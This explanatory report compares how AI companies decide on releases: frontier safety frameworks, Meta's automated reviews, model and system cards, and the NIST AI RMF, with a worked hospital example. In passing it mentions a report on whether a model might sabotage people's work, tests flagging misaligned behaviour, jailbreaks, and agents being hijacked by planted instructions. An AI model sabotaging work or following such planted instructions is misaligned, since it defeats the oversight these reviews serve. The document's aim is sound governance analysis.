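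In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI's approach is safer if the company really follows it, because the extra safeguards apply while the question is unresolved, but Anthropic's report gives outsiders more material to challenge.

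A company that writes its own rules can also relax them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that the breaches had little effect on safety. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it could do without approval from anyone outside the company. It argued that rushed tests were worse, which may well be true.

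### Google, Meta and IBM

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's framework. Google tests its most capable models against "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. If a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

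Google is clearer than OpenAI about separating testers from builders. In its technical reports on the Gemini models, it describes "assurance evaluations" that a team outside model development runs. These testers keep their questions secret and give the developers only general findings, so that nobody can train the model to pass. Google also sets requirements for finished applications. According to its 2025 progress report on responsible AI, executives with expertise in the subject make the launch decisions. The report doesn't cover what happens if a more senior executive disagrees with them.

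Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced a framework for deciding which models to release, including models that anyone can download. Meta began with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and worked back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. OpenAI says this framework partly inspired its five criteria. Under the 2025 text, Meta withholds a "high" risk model and stops developing a "critical" one until it can reduce the risk. Research and product teams assess the model, with reviewers from other fields where needed, and a leadership team approves it, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The people who built a model may therefore help to assess it, which matters more for a downloadable model than for a hosted one because Meta could not withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

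IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, and its process is closer to Microsoft's. Staff called AI ethics focal points work inside its business units, look for projects that raise concerns, and handle the simpler ones. They send the harder cases to a central AI Ethics Board with members from research, law, policy and business. A committee of senior leaders oversees the board. A focal point who works beside a product team is likely to hear about a project early but may find it awkward to object to a colleague's work, so it helps that the central board is further removed from the team.

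The table compares the formal processes. For Meta it covers the release of frontier models but not changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

| | What triggers a review | Who reviews | Independent of the product team? | Who decides or can overrule | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model or change that could reach a new danger threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Not guaranteed; leadership appoints the members | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Test results, reasons for release and, for High models, safeguards |
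| Anthropic | A model that may reach a capability threshold | Anthropic's staff, with outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | Partly; the Trust approves the outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 version; not named in the current policy's public history | Risk Reports, safety roadmap, system cards |
| Google | A frontier model, or an application ready for launch | Assurance testers and executive reviewers | Yes for the assurance testers | Internal governance bodies and executive reviewers | Model cards and safety framework |
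| Meta | A frontier model that might enable a catastrophe | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Only partly | A leadership team | Framework and accounts of some models |
| IBM | A project that raises ethical concerns | Focal points, then the AI Ethics Board | Yes for the board; focal points work in business units | The board, under a committee of senior leaders | The board's role and IBM's general policies |

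### Meta's automated risk reviews

Most of Meta's releases are changes to products such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, not frontier models. For years, Meta staff reviewed these changes for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of false or abusive content. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

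Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach users. The product team now fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks it found and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, for instance if the risk is new or the team asks for help, but no longer by default.

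Microsoft's process also starts with a questionnaire, but specialists then review sensitive uses whether or not the product team wants them to. At Meta, a team that misses a new kind of risk may never ask for the human review that could have found it.

Meta's main reason was speed. It said that it wanted to simplify decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones and auditing the results, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". There is a reasonable case for this, because a reviewer who spends the morning approving changes to button colours has less time for a feature that shows teenagers' locations to strangers, and software applies rules consistently. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told NPR that AI could help Meta work faster and cut duplicated effort, provided that people checked it.

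But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to call low-risk as a group. One former executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risks. A current employee thought the change irresponsible because the human reviewers were there to imagine how things could go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

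Krieger's objection is the most serious, because better software would not fix the problem it raises. An AI system may assess a questionnaire perfectly and still approve a harmful feature if a rushed engineer described it badly. Audits could catch such cases, but those done after launch find the harm only once people have suffered it.

Meta could not abolish these reviews, because its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires it to assess new products for privacy risks. According to the documents NPR obtained, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, the New York Times reported. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy compliance for Meta's products, told staff that moving from individual manual reviews to a more automated process had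 made the results more accurate and reliable. The cuts make the new process harder to reverse and leave fewer people to handle the novel and complex cases that Meta had promised to keep for human experts.

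## What does a model card contain, and how can it hold back a release?

Whoever decides on a release, whether a chief executive or a review board, needs evidence they can check. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card to inform people who choose, regulate or are affected by a model. A company can also use one internally to decide whether a model is ready to release.

### The nine sections

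The proposed card has nine sections. The table lists the question for each section and the answer Mitchell and colleagues gave in their sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Question | Answer for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when and how? | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network first trained to recognise faces |
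| Intended use | What is it for, and what should nobody use it for? | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | What might make it work better or worse? | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity |
| Metrics | How do the developers measure performance, and why that way? | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
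| Evaluation data | What did they test it on? | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | What did it learn from? | A different part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | How well did it do, for each group and combination of groups? | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Whom could it harm, and what did the developers do about it? | The photos show public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
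| Caveats and recommendations | What else should a user know? | The tests did not cover race or skin type |

The smile detector is unsuitable for detecting emotions because the people who labelled the photos recorded only whether a face appeared to be smiling. A shop that used the model to measure its customers' happiness would learn only whether they appeared to be smiling.

Under "factors", developers list what is likely to affect performance and then what they tested. A reader can compare the two lists to see what the developers didn't test. For the smile detector, the researchers listed race, skin type and lighting as relevant but tested only age and gender, because no public collection of smiling faces had the other labels.

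Developers have to explain their choice of metrics because different mistakes hurt different people. A surveillance system's operators, for example, may care most that it doesn't miss anyone, while the people it watches may care most about false detections. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates and stating which one the developers prioritized. They also ask for the decision threshold, the score above which the model labels a case positive. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, so a developer who chose it after seeing the results could make either error rate look good.

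The evaluation data should include difficult cases as well as typical ones. If a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are all similar, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests testing it once on people like the staff and again on a group that includes children, elderly people and others from outside the workplace.

Ideally, the card describes the training data in as much detail as the evaluation data. If a developer can't do this, for instance because the training data is a trade secret, Mitchell and colleagues would accept basic details, such as how the data is spread across groups. Developers can describe both datasets further in datasheets, which Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card paper, and other researchers proposed in 2018. They took the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. IBM researchers proposed FactSheets the same year. In a FactSheet,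 the supplier of an AI service describes the whole service, which may contain several models, so FactSheets are closer to today's application cards than to model cards.

### Results for separate groups

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down results by group because an average can hide a serious problem. They noted that this had already happened with cars and medicines. Engineers added crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

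The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a company has built a classifier that sorts photographs of skin by whether a doctor should examine the patient. The company tests it on 900 people with lighter skin (group A) and 100 with darker skin (group B). Its release rule allows an error rate of at most 8% in any group.

| | People tested | Errors | Error rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
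| Group A | 900 | 36 | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 14 | 14% | 7% to 21% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 4% to 6% |

The classifier fails the rule on group B, where it is wrong about one person in seven. The overall rate of 5% looks safe only because nine in ten of the people tested were from group A.

The last column shows how much chance could have affected the results. A common approximation for the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the number of people tested. For group B this gives 0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/100), or about 14% plus or minus 7 percentage points. If the company repeated the test many times with new people, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

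The company needs evidence that the product is safe before releasing it, and group B's results don't provide that. The interval starts just below the 8% limit, so the product team could argue that the classifier might be good enough, but the true rate could also be 20%. The sensible response is to test more people from group B. If the classifier made 140 errors in 1,000 cases, the interval would narrow to between 12% and 16%, which is entirely above the limit.

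Small samples can also let a bad product pass. If the company had tested only 20 people from group B and found one error, the measured rate would be 5%, but the true rate could be above 20%. If the card gave only the percentage, this result would look as reliable as one from 2,000 people. The card therefore has to give sample sizes, and a careful company would set a minimum sample size. It could also require the whole confidence interval to fall below 8%. A group with a measured error rate of 5% would then need a little over 200 people to pass.

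Testing one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman who joined a failed discrimination lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of a job. Model cards should therefore include results for combinations of characteristics. These combined groups are often small. If only a tenth of the people in group B are over 70, the test covers just ten of them.

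Deciding who belongs in which group can also be hard. Developers may need sensitive information, such as a person's race, to test whether a model treats people unfairly. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels people chose for themselves, or ones clearly marked as someone else's impression, and advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts.

Their second sample card reports such tests on a classifier in Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The researchers put the names of different groups into the same sentence templates to compare the scores fairly. The first version of the classifier performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a fault users had already noticed. The fifth version treated the groups much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams might find such faults earlier if cards were a standard part of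 each launch.

### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector has only two possible answers, so its developers can count the wrong ones. When a chatbot gives advice about a divorce, there is no single right answer to compare it with. Its developers also can't list everything else people will ask it, so they have to choose which harms to look for and design a test for each.

The model's safeguards matter too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share an underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A card that covered only the model would be identical for both products, even though a criminal could probably do more damage with Mythos.

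Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how documentation works in practice. They point out that a component may behave differently in a larger system. Several of the proposals therefore recommend documenting the whole system as well as its parts, as a system card does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, covers the Fable and Mythos configurations together and explains why the company released the model in two forms.

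The November 2026 system card for Fable 5.2 shows how far these documents have moved from the original design. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card summarizes the model's training, then presents tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These cover biological threats and the model's ability to act on its own, and include a report on its capabilities by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic also updates its assessment of alignment risk, the danger that the model will act against its developers' intentions.

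Later sections cover cybersecurity, safeguards against harmful requests, and the safety of agents, including whether someone could use them to run influence campaigns or hijack them with planted instructions. The card also includes an assessment of the model's own welfare. The first five sections mostly concern dangerous abilities and misuse, whereas Mitchell and colleagues were mainly worried about models that work badly for some people.

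System cards are also much longer. The one for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Winecoff and Bogen had already warned that the technical reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which can exceed 50 pages, may be too difficult for people without a technical background. An executive is unlikely to read 200 pages before approving a launch, so a company that bases the decision on a system card also needs a short summary of the most important results.

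OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra combines test results and safeguards in a similar way. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. The comparison helps customers choose between the two models, but a release rule also needs an absolute limit, because half of a high rate can still be too high.

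*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) proposes updating the original format by dividing the ethics section in two. One part would cover trustworthiness, including reliability, security and privacy. The other would keep the original questions about harms and safeguards under the heading of risk management. This would probably make cards more useful for release decisions, since it is easier to set a test for security than for "ethical considerations". But Kennedy-Mayo and Gord note that the qualities of trustworthiness can conflict. For example, making a model easier to explain may make it less accurate, and someone still has to decide which matters more.

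### Microsoft's card templates

In the past year Microsoft revised its template for model cards, partly to meet new legal requirements, and introduced templates for applications and platform services. It began using the new templates in January 2026 and published 20 application and platform cards in the first months. A team of policy, legal and engineering staff periodically reviews the documentation for its models.

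The card for Copilot Cowork shows what the application template covers. It begins with the product's features and intended uses, then names the underlying models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Sections on performance, limitations, tests and safeguards follow. According to the performance section, Microsoft optimised Cowork for English, and it may do worse on long tasks in which many steps depend on each other. The original model card covers such conditions in its "factors" section, although the Cowork card doesn't give separate results for each language.

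Microsoft tested Cowork with its safeguards switched on. This is a sensible way to find out what customers will experience, but it does not show how the product would behave if a safeguard failed. Testing with safeguards on and off, as Microsoft did with MAI-Image-1, gives reviewers a better idea of how much depends on the filters.

Microsoft also describes what it considers a bad result, such as an email to the wrong person, a skipped step or an action without proper approval. The card sets no maximum rate for these failures, but a reviewer could add one for each and use the limits as a release rule.

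Not every product has moved to the new format. Microsoft (2026) still publishes a "Transparency Note" for the version of Copilot for personal accounts, while the version for organisations has an application card. Anyone comparing the safety of the two has to work from two different kinds of document.

### Using a card as a release gate

The simplest way to use a model card to hold back a release is to bar the launch until the card is complete. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* describes free software that includes a JSON schema, a machine-readable definition of the fields in a card. A company could have its release software check each card against a schema like this and block the launch if the sample size is missing or the list of unsuitable uses is empty.

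Software can easily check that every field in a model card is filled in, but it is much worse at judging whether the answers are meaningful. A team in a hurry could write "no known limitations" and pass, so someone outside the team needs to read the card and have the power to send it back. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers can't determine who might be harmed or how badly, they should record that they considered the question and still don't know. A reviewer can then decide whether the company can accept that uncertainty. Studies such as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examine how well developers fill in their cards; the 2024 study analysed 32,000 of them.

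A company can also compare the results in the card with set limits. In the skin example, the classifier fails because its error rate for group B is above the 8% limit. The company has to set the limit, the metric, the decision threshold and the minimum sample size before anyone sees the results, because otherwise a team under pressure can look for a combination that passes.

The company also has to watch for changes to the card's other sections, because the team could try to pass review by narrowing the intended use to "patients with lighter skin". That would accurately describe where the classifier works, but a clinic could not reasonably turn other patients away, so the tool would probably be used on them too.

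Microsoft's account of its image generator MAI-Image-2 shows why a published limit is useful. Staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 images and found that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. The worrying ones were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and the safety system blocked all sexualised content involving children. Microsoft judged the risk to be low, which may well have been right, but "a very small number" could mean five harmful images or 25, and readers can't tell which would have stopped the release.

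In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is a bad result. A company can usually still release a model that reaches a threshold, but under policies like OpenAI's and Google's, it must first show that its safeguards are strong enough, so safeguard test results need thresholds too.

A company can also require a named person to accept the residual risk in writing. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its teams must record the risk that remains and their reasons for going ahead. Such a record would hold back a release only if the company barred the launch until someone with enough authority had signed it.

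A useful signature covers a specific risk for a set period. The executive responsible for the skin classifier might approve a three-month trial while the team tests more people from group B, on condition that a doctor checks every photograph the classifier marks as harmless. If the classifier later misses a cancer, nobody can claim that the company didn't know about the 14% error rate. But the thresholds are only advisory if an executive can waive any of them, so a company should decide in advance which ones nobody may waive.

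The signature also has to refer to a dated version of the card, because cards change. Anthropic corrected several mistakes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it. Some figures had "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the description of one test gave the wrong setting for the model's best result. These errors were small, but if a larger one were found, the company would need to know exactly what the person who approved the release had read.

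### Cards written for outside readers

A card that developers write after deciding to release a product may have the same nine sections, and even the same numbers, as one written beforehand. It can help customers choose a product and avoid its weaknesses. But because the release is already decided, the developers may be tempted to emphasise the tests that went well, and if they find a gap in the testing, they can only disclose it.

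If developers write the model card during development, having to list the groups missing from the test data may lead them to add some of those groups before launch. Winecoff and Bogen recommend recording the development process as it happens for another reason. People can't tell from a finished product who labelled the data, which reviews took place or what the team did about the risks, and this information may be very hard to reconstruct later.

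They also found that teams often lack the time and incentives to write good documentation, and that the work fits badly into their daily routines. A release gate gives teams an incentive to write the card, since the product can't launch without it, but it may also encourage them to write the least that will pass.

Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of card they are reading. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised more details of its safety tests in the system card "at launch". Outsiders could not use that card to object before the release, but OpenAI's own decision-makers may have had the same results weeks earlier. Winecoff and Bogen similarly distinguish documentation from transparency, because a company may keep thorough internal records that it never publishes, and the public version may leave out the most important details.

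Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and doubted that a standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They also recommended outside audits and hostile testing, and wanted developers to include public test data so that others could repeat the tests. This is harder with generative AI, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data. Google's assurance testers keep their questions secret for this reason. An outside auditor could still check the results if Google shared the questions in confidence.

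## How do reviews and model cards fit the NIST framework?

Sensitive-use reviews and model cards can meet only part of the NIST framework, which covers everything an organisation does about AI risk, from training its staff to retiring old systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, lists 72 outcomes to aim for, only one of which is a decision on whether a system should go ahead.

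### The four functions

NIST sorts the 72 outcomes into four functions. Govern concerns the whole organisation. Under this function, a company decides who is responsible for AI risk, trains those people, keeps a list of its AI systems and plans how to retire those systems.

Map, Measure and Manage apply to particular systems. In Map, staff work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. They also record the company's risk tolerance, or how much risk it will accept to achieve its aims. In Measure, they test for the risks they found, starting with the most significant, and note any risk they can't measure. In Manage, the company uses the results to decide whether to proceed, what to do about each risk, and when to switch the system off.

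Once its governance is in place, a company can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most companies to begin with Map. NIST also expects companies to repeat the work. If a hospital starts using its appointment scheduler to decide which patients are most urgent, the risks change and someone has to map them again.

NIST has no function for release and scatters the relevant provisions among the four, so the release step that Microsoft adds is useful.

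### The provisions that bear on release

NIST says that after the Map function, an organisation should know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Stopping is easiest at this point, before anyone has spent a year building the product or promised it to customers. But NIST says this in the introduction to Map rather than in a numbered outcome, so a company that works only from the numbered outcomes could miss it.

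Under Measure 1.3, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors" should take part in regular assessments. Because of the "and/or", a company can meet this outcome using only its own employees, even if they report to the same vice president as the developers. Microsoft's AI Red Team and Google's assurance testers would qualify. It is less clear whether Meta's automated reviews would, because for most launches the product team describes its own feature and software makes the decision. NIST also does not give assessors a say in whether a system is released.

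Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass-fail test. The company should show that the system is safe, that the residual risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when people use it beyond the limits of its knowledge. But the company sets that tolerance itself, under Map 1.5, so it can make the test easier to pass by tolerating more risk.

Manage 1.1 is the release decision, in which the company determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. A product can therefore fail because it is useless or because it is dangerous. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, recommends formally weighing the risks against the benefits and notes that AI may not be the right solution.

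NIST doesn't say who should make this decision, only that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive can accept a risk against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and neither Manage 1.1 nor Govern 2.3 seems to rule that out.

Under Manage 1.4, the company documents the residual risks to the organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. The Playbook suggests recording which risks the company has accepted, passed on to someone else or barely reduced. It also suggests telling customers about known limitations, requirements for safe operation and suitable warning labels. Disclosure is only a suggestion, so a company could meet Manage 1.4 with a record that no customer sees.

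NIST also defines residual risk in two slightly different ways. In Manage 1.4 it is the sum of all "unmitigated" risks. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, it is the risk that remains after treatment. The second definition is safer. Under the first, a company with a weak filter could argue that it has mitigated the risk and has nothing left to document, even though whatever the filter misses can still hurt patients.

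### The Generative AI Profile

The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile range from the faults of a single answer to effects on society.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements presented with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
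| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of health, location and other personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it needlessly or becoming emotionally attached |
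| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of misleading content |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

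The profile covers only risks for which NIST had evidence in July 2024, and parts of it are now dated. It cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. Anthropic now puts strong safeguards against biological misuse on the version of its model that is available to everyone.

NIST suggests actions for each risk and numbers them by function and outcome. GV-1.3-002, the second suggestion under Govern 1.3, is the closest the profile comes to a release gate. Under it, a company would set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of its "go/no-go" process for approving deployment. NIST doesn't specify the thresholds, so each company has to choose its own.

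Other suggestions help make such thresholds work. The people who run red teaming and similar exercises should not have helped develop the same model (MS-1.3-003). Test results should reach those who can approve the release (MS-2.3-003), since an executive who sees only a summary from the product team may never learn about a bad result.

GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to stop developing or deploying a generative AI system that poses unacceptable risk. For systems already in use, GV-1.7-001 calls for protocols to deactivate them, and MG-2.4-004 calls for criteria for when to do so. A company needs both, because without the criteria it will have to argue about what counts as unacceptable while customers are using the product.

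The profile lists no actions under Manage 1.1, which covers the final decision, or Manage 1.4, which covers residual risk. A company that builds generative AI therefore has to rely on the general Playbook for both.

### Testing before deployment

In the profile's section on testing before deployment, NIST warns that companies may test unsystematically, or in conditions unlike those in which people will use the product. It gives the example of trying out models on video games or on exams designed for humans, such as professional licensing exams. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable in that field. A model that passes a medical exam may still do poorly with patients' messages, which are often vague and leave out the important symptom.

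Attempts to jailbreak a model are similarly limited. They can show that someone can get a dangerous answer out of it, but may not show how often ordinary users get a wrong one. Standard benchmarks can also mislead, because small changes in wording may change a model's answers and people use AI products in more settings than any benchmark covers.

NIST suggests adding field tests, in which researchers study how people use the output and what they do next, and asking users and affected communities for their views. It also recommends estimating the error in each measurement and checking that the measurement captures what it is supposed to (MS-2.13-001). These steps would address the doubts Microsoft's own researchers have about tests in which one AI system judges another.

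All this weakens the thresholds in GV-1.3-002, because a strict limit on unsafe answers does little if the test misses them.

### An assistant that drafts replies to patients

Suppose a software company wants to sell hospitals an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. A nurse reads each draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. The company builds the assistant on another developer's language model. The company and the figures below are invented.

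Under Govern, the company decides who may approve a medical product and by what rules. It consults the law on medical software and privacy, its existing policies, and its record of past incidents. It then writes a release policy that gives the decision to the chief medical officer, who has no sales target, and requires teams to set safety limits before testing begins. Because a wrong reply could injure someone, the company requires a sensitive-use review of the assistant.

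In the Map function, the company asks what could go wrong and whether it should build the assistant at all. Staff read old messages with the names removed, interview nurses and patients, and study the card for the underlying language model. They worry about a message from a patient whose lips have swollen since she started taking new blood pressure tablets. Some common drugs of this kind can cause swelling that spreads to the throat and blocks breathing, so she could die if a draft calls the swelling a mild side effect.

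The team also finds that the assistant might invent a dose, reveal another patient's details or write worse replies in Spanish. Nurses might stop reading the drafts carefully. The team records these risks in an impact assessment and decides that the assistant may fail to direct patients to urgent care in at most 1% of urgent cases, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit. It also compares the assistant with a cheaper alternative, standard replies written by doctors. The company decides to go ahead, but only if a nurse sends every reply.

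In Measure, nurses and doctors from outside the development team test whether the assistant meets the limit in conditions like those of a real clinic. They give it 400 urgent messages, and 12 of its drafts fail to direct the patient to urgent care. The failure rate is 3%, with an interval of roughly 1.3% to 4.7%, so the assistant does not meet the limit. The developers add a filter that withholds the draft and alerts a nurse when a message seems urgent. The testers then use 600 new messages, because the developers could have adjusted the filter to suit the old ones. There is one failure, a rate of about 0.2%, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.9%, just inside the limit.

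The testers also plant 90 unsafe drafts in a simulated inbox to see what nurses do with them. The nurses send 27 (30%) without correcting the danger. The results go into a test report and the assistant's application card. The company decides that the assistant has met its limit and passes the evidence to the chief medical officer. That evidence includes the worrying result from the nurses, for which nobody had set a limit.

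In the Manage function, the chief medical officer has to decide whether the assistant does its job, how much risk remains, and whether to release it. At one failure in 600, a hospital that receives 3,600 urgent messages a year would get about six unsafe drafts, and nurses would send about two of them. If the true failure rate is at the top of the interval, the number is closer to ten. Both figures could be too low, because nurses may be less alert in a real clinic, where unsafe drafts are much rarer than in the test.

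Whether two dangerous replies a year is acceptable depends partly on how many such replies nurses send when they write everything themselves. NIST recommends such a human baseline for systems that support or replace human work, but warns that it is difficult to establish because AI systems do tasks differently from people. If nurses on their own would send five dangerous replies a year, the assistant could make patients safer. The number of hospitals using the product also matters, because two dangerous replies a year at one hospital could become 200 a year across a hundred hospitals at the same failure rate.

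The chief medical officer approves a three-month trial at two hospitals and asks them to count dangerous replies with and without the assistant. She signs a release decision that records her reasons. The company gives both hospitals a statement of the residual risk and agrees to switch the assistant off if a draft contributes to a serious injury.

### What the review and the card leave out

A sensitive-use review and a card would supply much of this evidence, but not all of it.

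| NIST outcome | What the review supplies | What the card supplies | What the company still has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and possible harms (Map 1.1 and 5.1) | A check on uses, misuse and the people affected | Intended and unsuitable uses | The expected benefits, and a comparison with standard replies |
| Assessment by outsiders (Measure 1.3) | Experts who did not build the assistant | Results of any outside tests | Further assessments after updates |
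| Risk within tolerance (Measure 2.6) | A judgment on whether the results are good enough | Test results and known limitations | A limit set in advance, and a test of nurses using the assistant |
| Decision to proceed (Manage 1.1) | Advice, or a veto if the company gives reviewers one | Evidence, but no decision | A signed decision by a named person |
| Residual risk (Manage 1.4) | A list of remaining concerns, often internal | A public description of some of them | An estimate that each hospital can apply to its own patients |
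| Switching the system off (Manage 2.4) | Requirements, if reviewers think of them | Nothing in the original nine sections | Criteria, and a person with the power to act |

The card fits best in Measure. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests documenting a model's proposed use, assumptions, limitations, data and ethical considerations (MS-2.9-002), most of which were already in the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. But the developer of the underlying language model wrote its card without knowing about the patient-reply assistant, so the card can't include the 3% failure rate or the test with nurses. A company that only read this card would have missed the main danger. NIST suggests that companies both read the cards of models they buy (MG-3.1-005) and reassess a model for any use that the original tests did not cover (MG-3.1-003).

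The review fits best in Map and in the outside assessment under Measure. Its weakness is that reviewers concentrate on harm. They may readily spot that a swollen lip is an emergency but never ask whether standard replies written by doctors would work just as well.

Neither the review nor the card covers patients properly. The end user of this assistant is arguably the nurse, and the organisation that acquires it is the hospital. A company could document the risks to both under Manage 1.4 without telling patients anything. NIST suggests that companies consider disclosing the use of generative AI (MP-5.1-003), but this also refers to end users. For this product, it would be sensible to tell patients that software helped write the reply and that they should phone if they feel worse.

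### What a claim to be aligned means

A company that says it is aligned with the NIST framework may have done everything in the example above, or much less. NIST lets organisations choose among the categories and outcomes, and tells them on its FAQ page that they can borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. Two companies could therefore both claim alignment and share hardly any practices.

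A claim to be aligned with the NIST framework also doesn't mean that a product met a particular standard of safety. If the company in the example had set its limit at 5% instead of 1%, the first version of the assistant, which had no filter, would have passed. At the same hospital, it would have produced about 108 unsafe drafts a year, and nurses would have sent about 32 of them. The company could have mapped, measured, managed and documented all this and still called itself aligned with the framework.

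NIST leaves the limits open because how much risk is acceptable depends on the use, the industry and the law, and changes over time. A single limit for both a patient-reply assistant and a tool that suggests film titles would make no sense. NIST also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people can't settle how much risk to tolerate. Such disagreements are common in medicine, employment and policing, the fields where sensitive-use reviews matter most.

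The NIST framework has no formal certification, according to *NIST AI RMF*, a guide from I.S. Partners, which sells compliance services. Companies that claim to follow the framework usually support the claim by assessing themselves. They can also hire an auditor, but the resulting opinion is the auditor's, not NIST's. ISO 42001, by contrast, does offer certification, and Copilot Health has a certificate under that standard.

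A supplier's claim to align with the framework is still useful, because it gives customers specific things to ask for. A hospital, for example, can ask for the Manage 1.4 record of residual risk, the limits set before testing, and the name of the person who made the Manage 1.1 decision. A supplier that can't produce any of these has probably adopted little more than the framework's vocabulary. Some laws also refer to the framework, which gives companies another reason to claim alignment.

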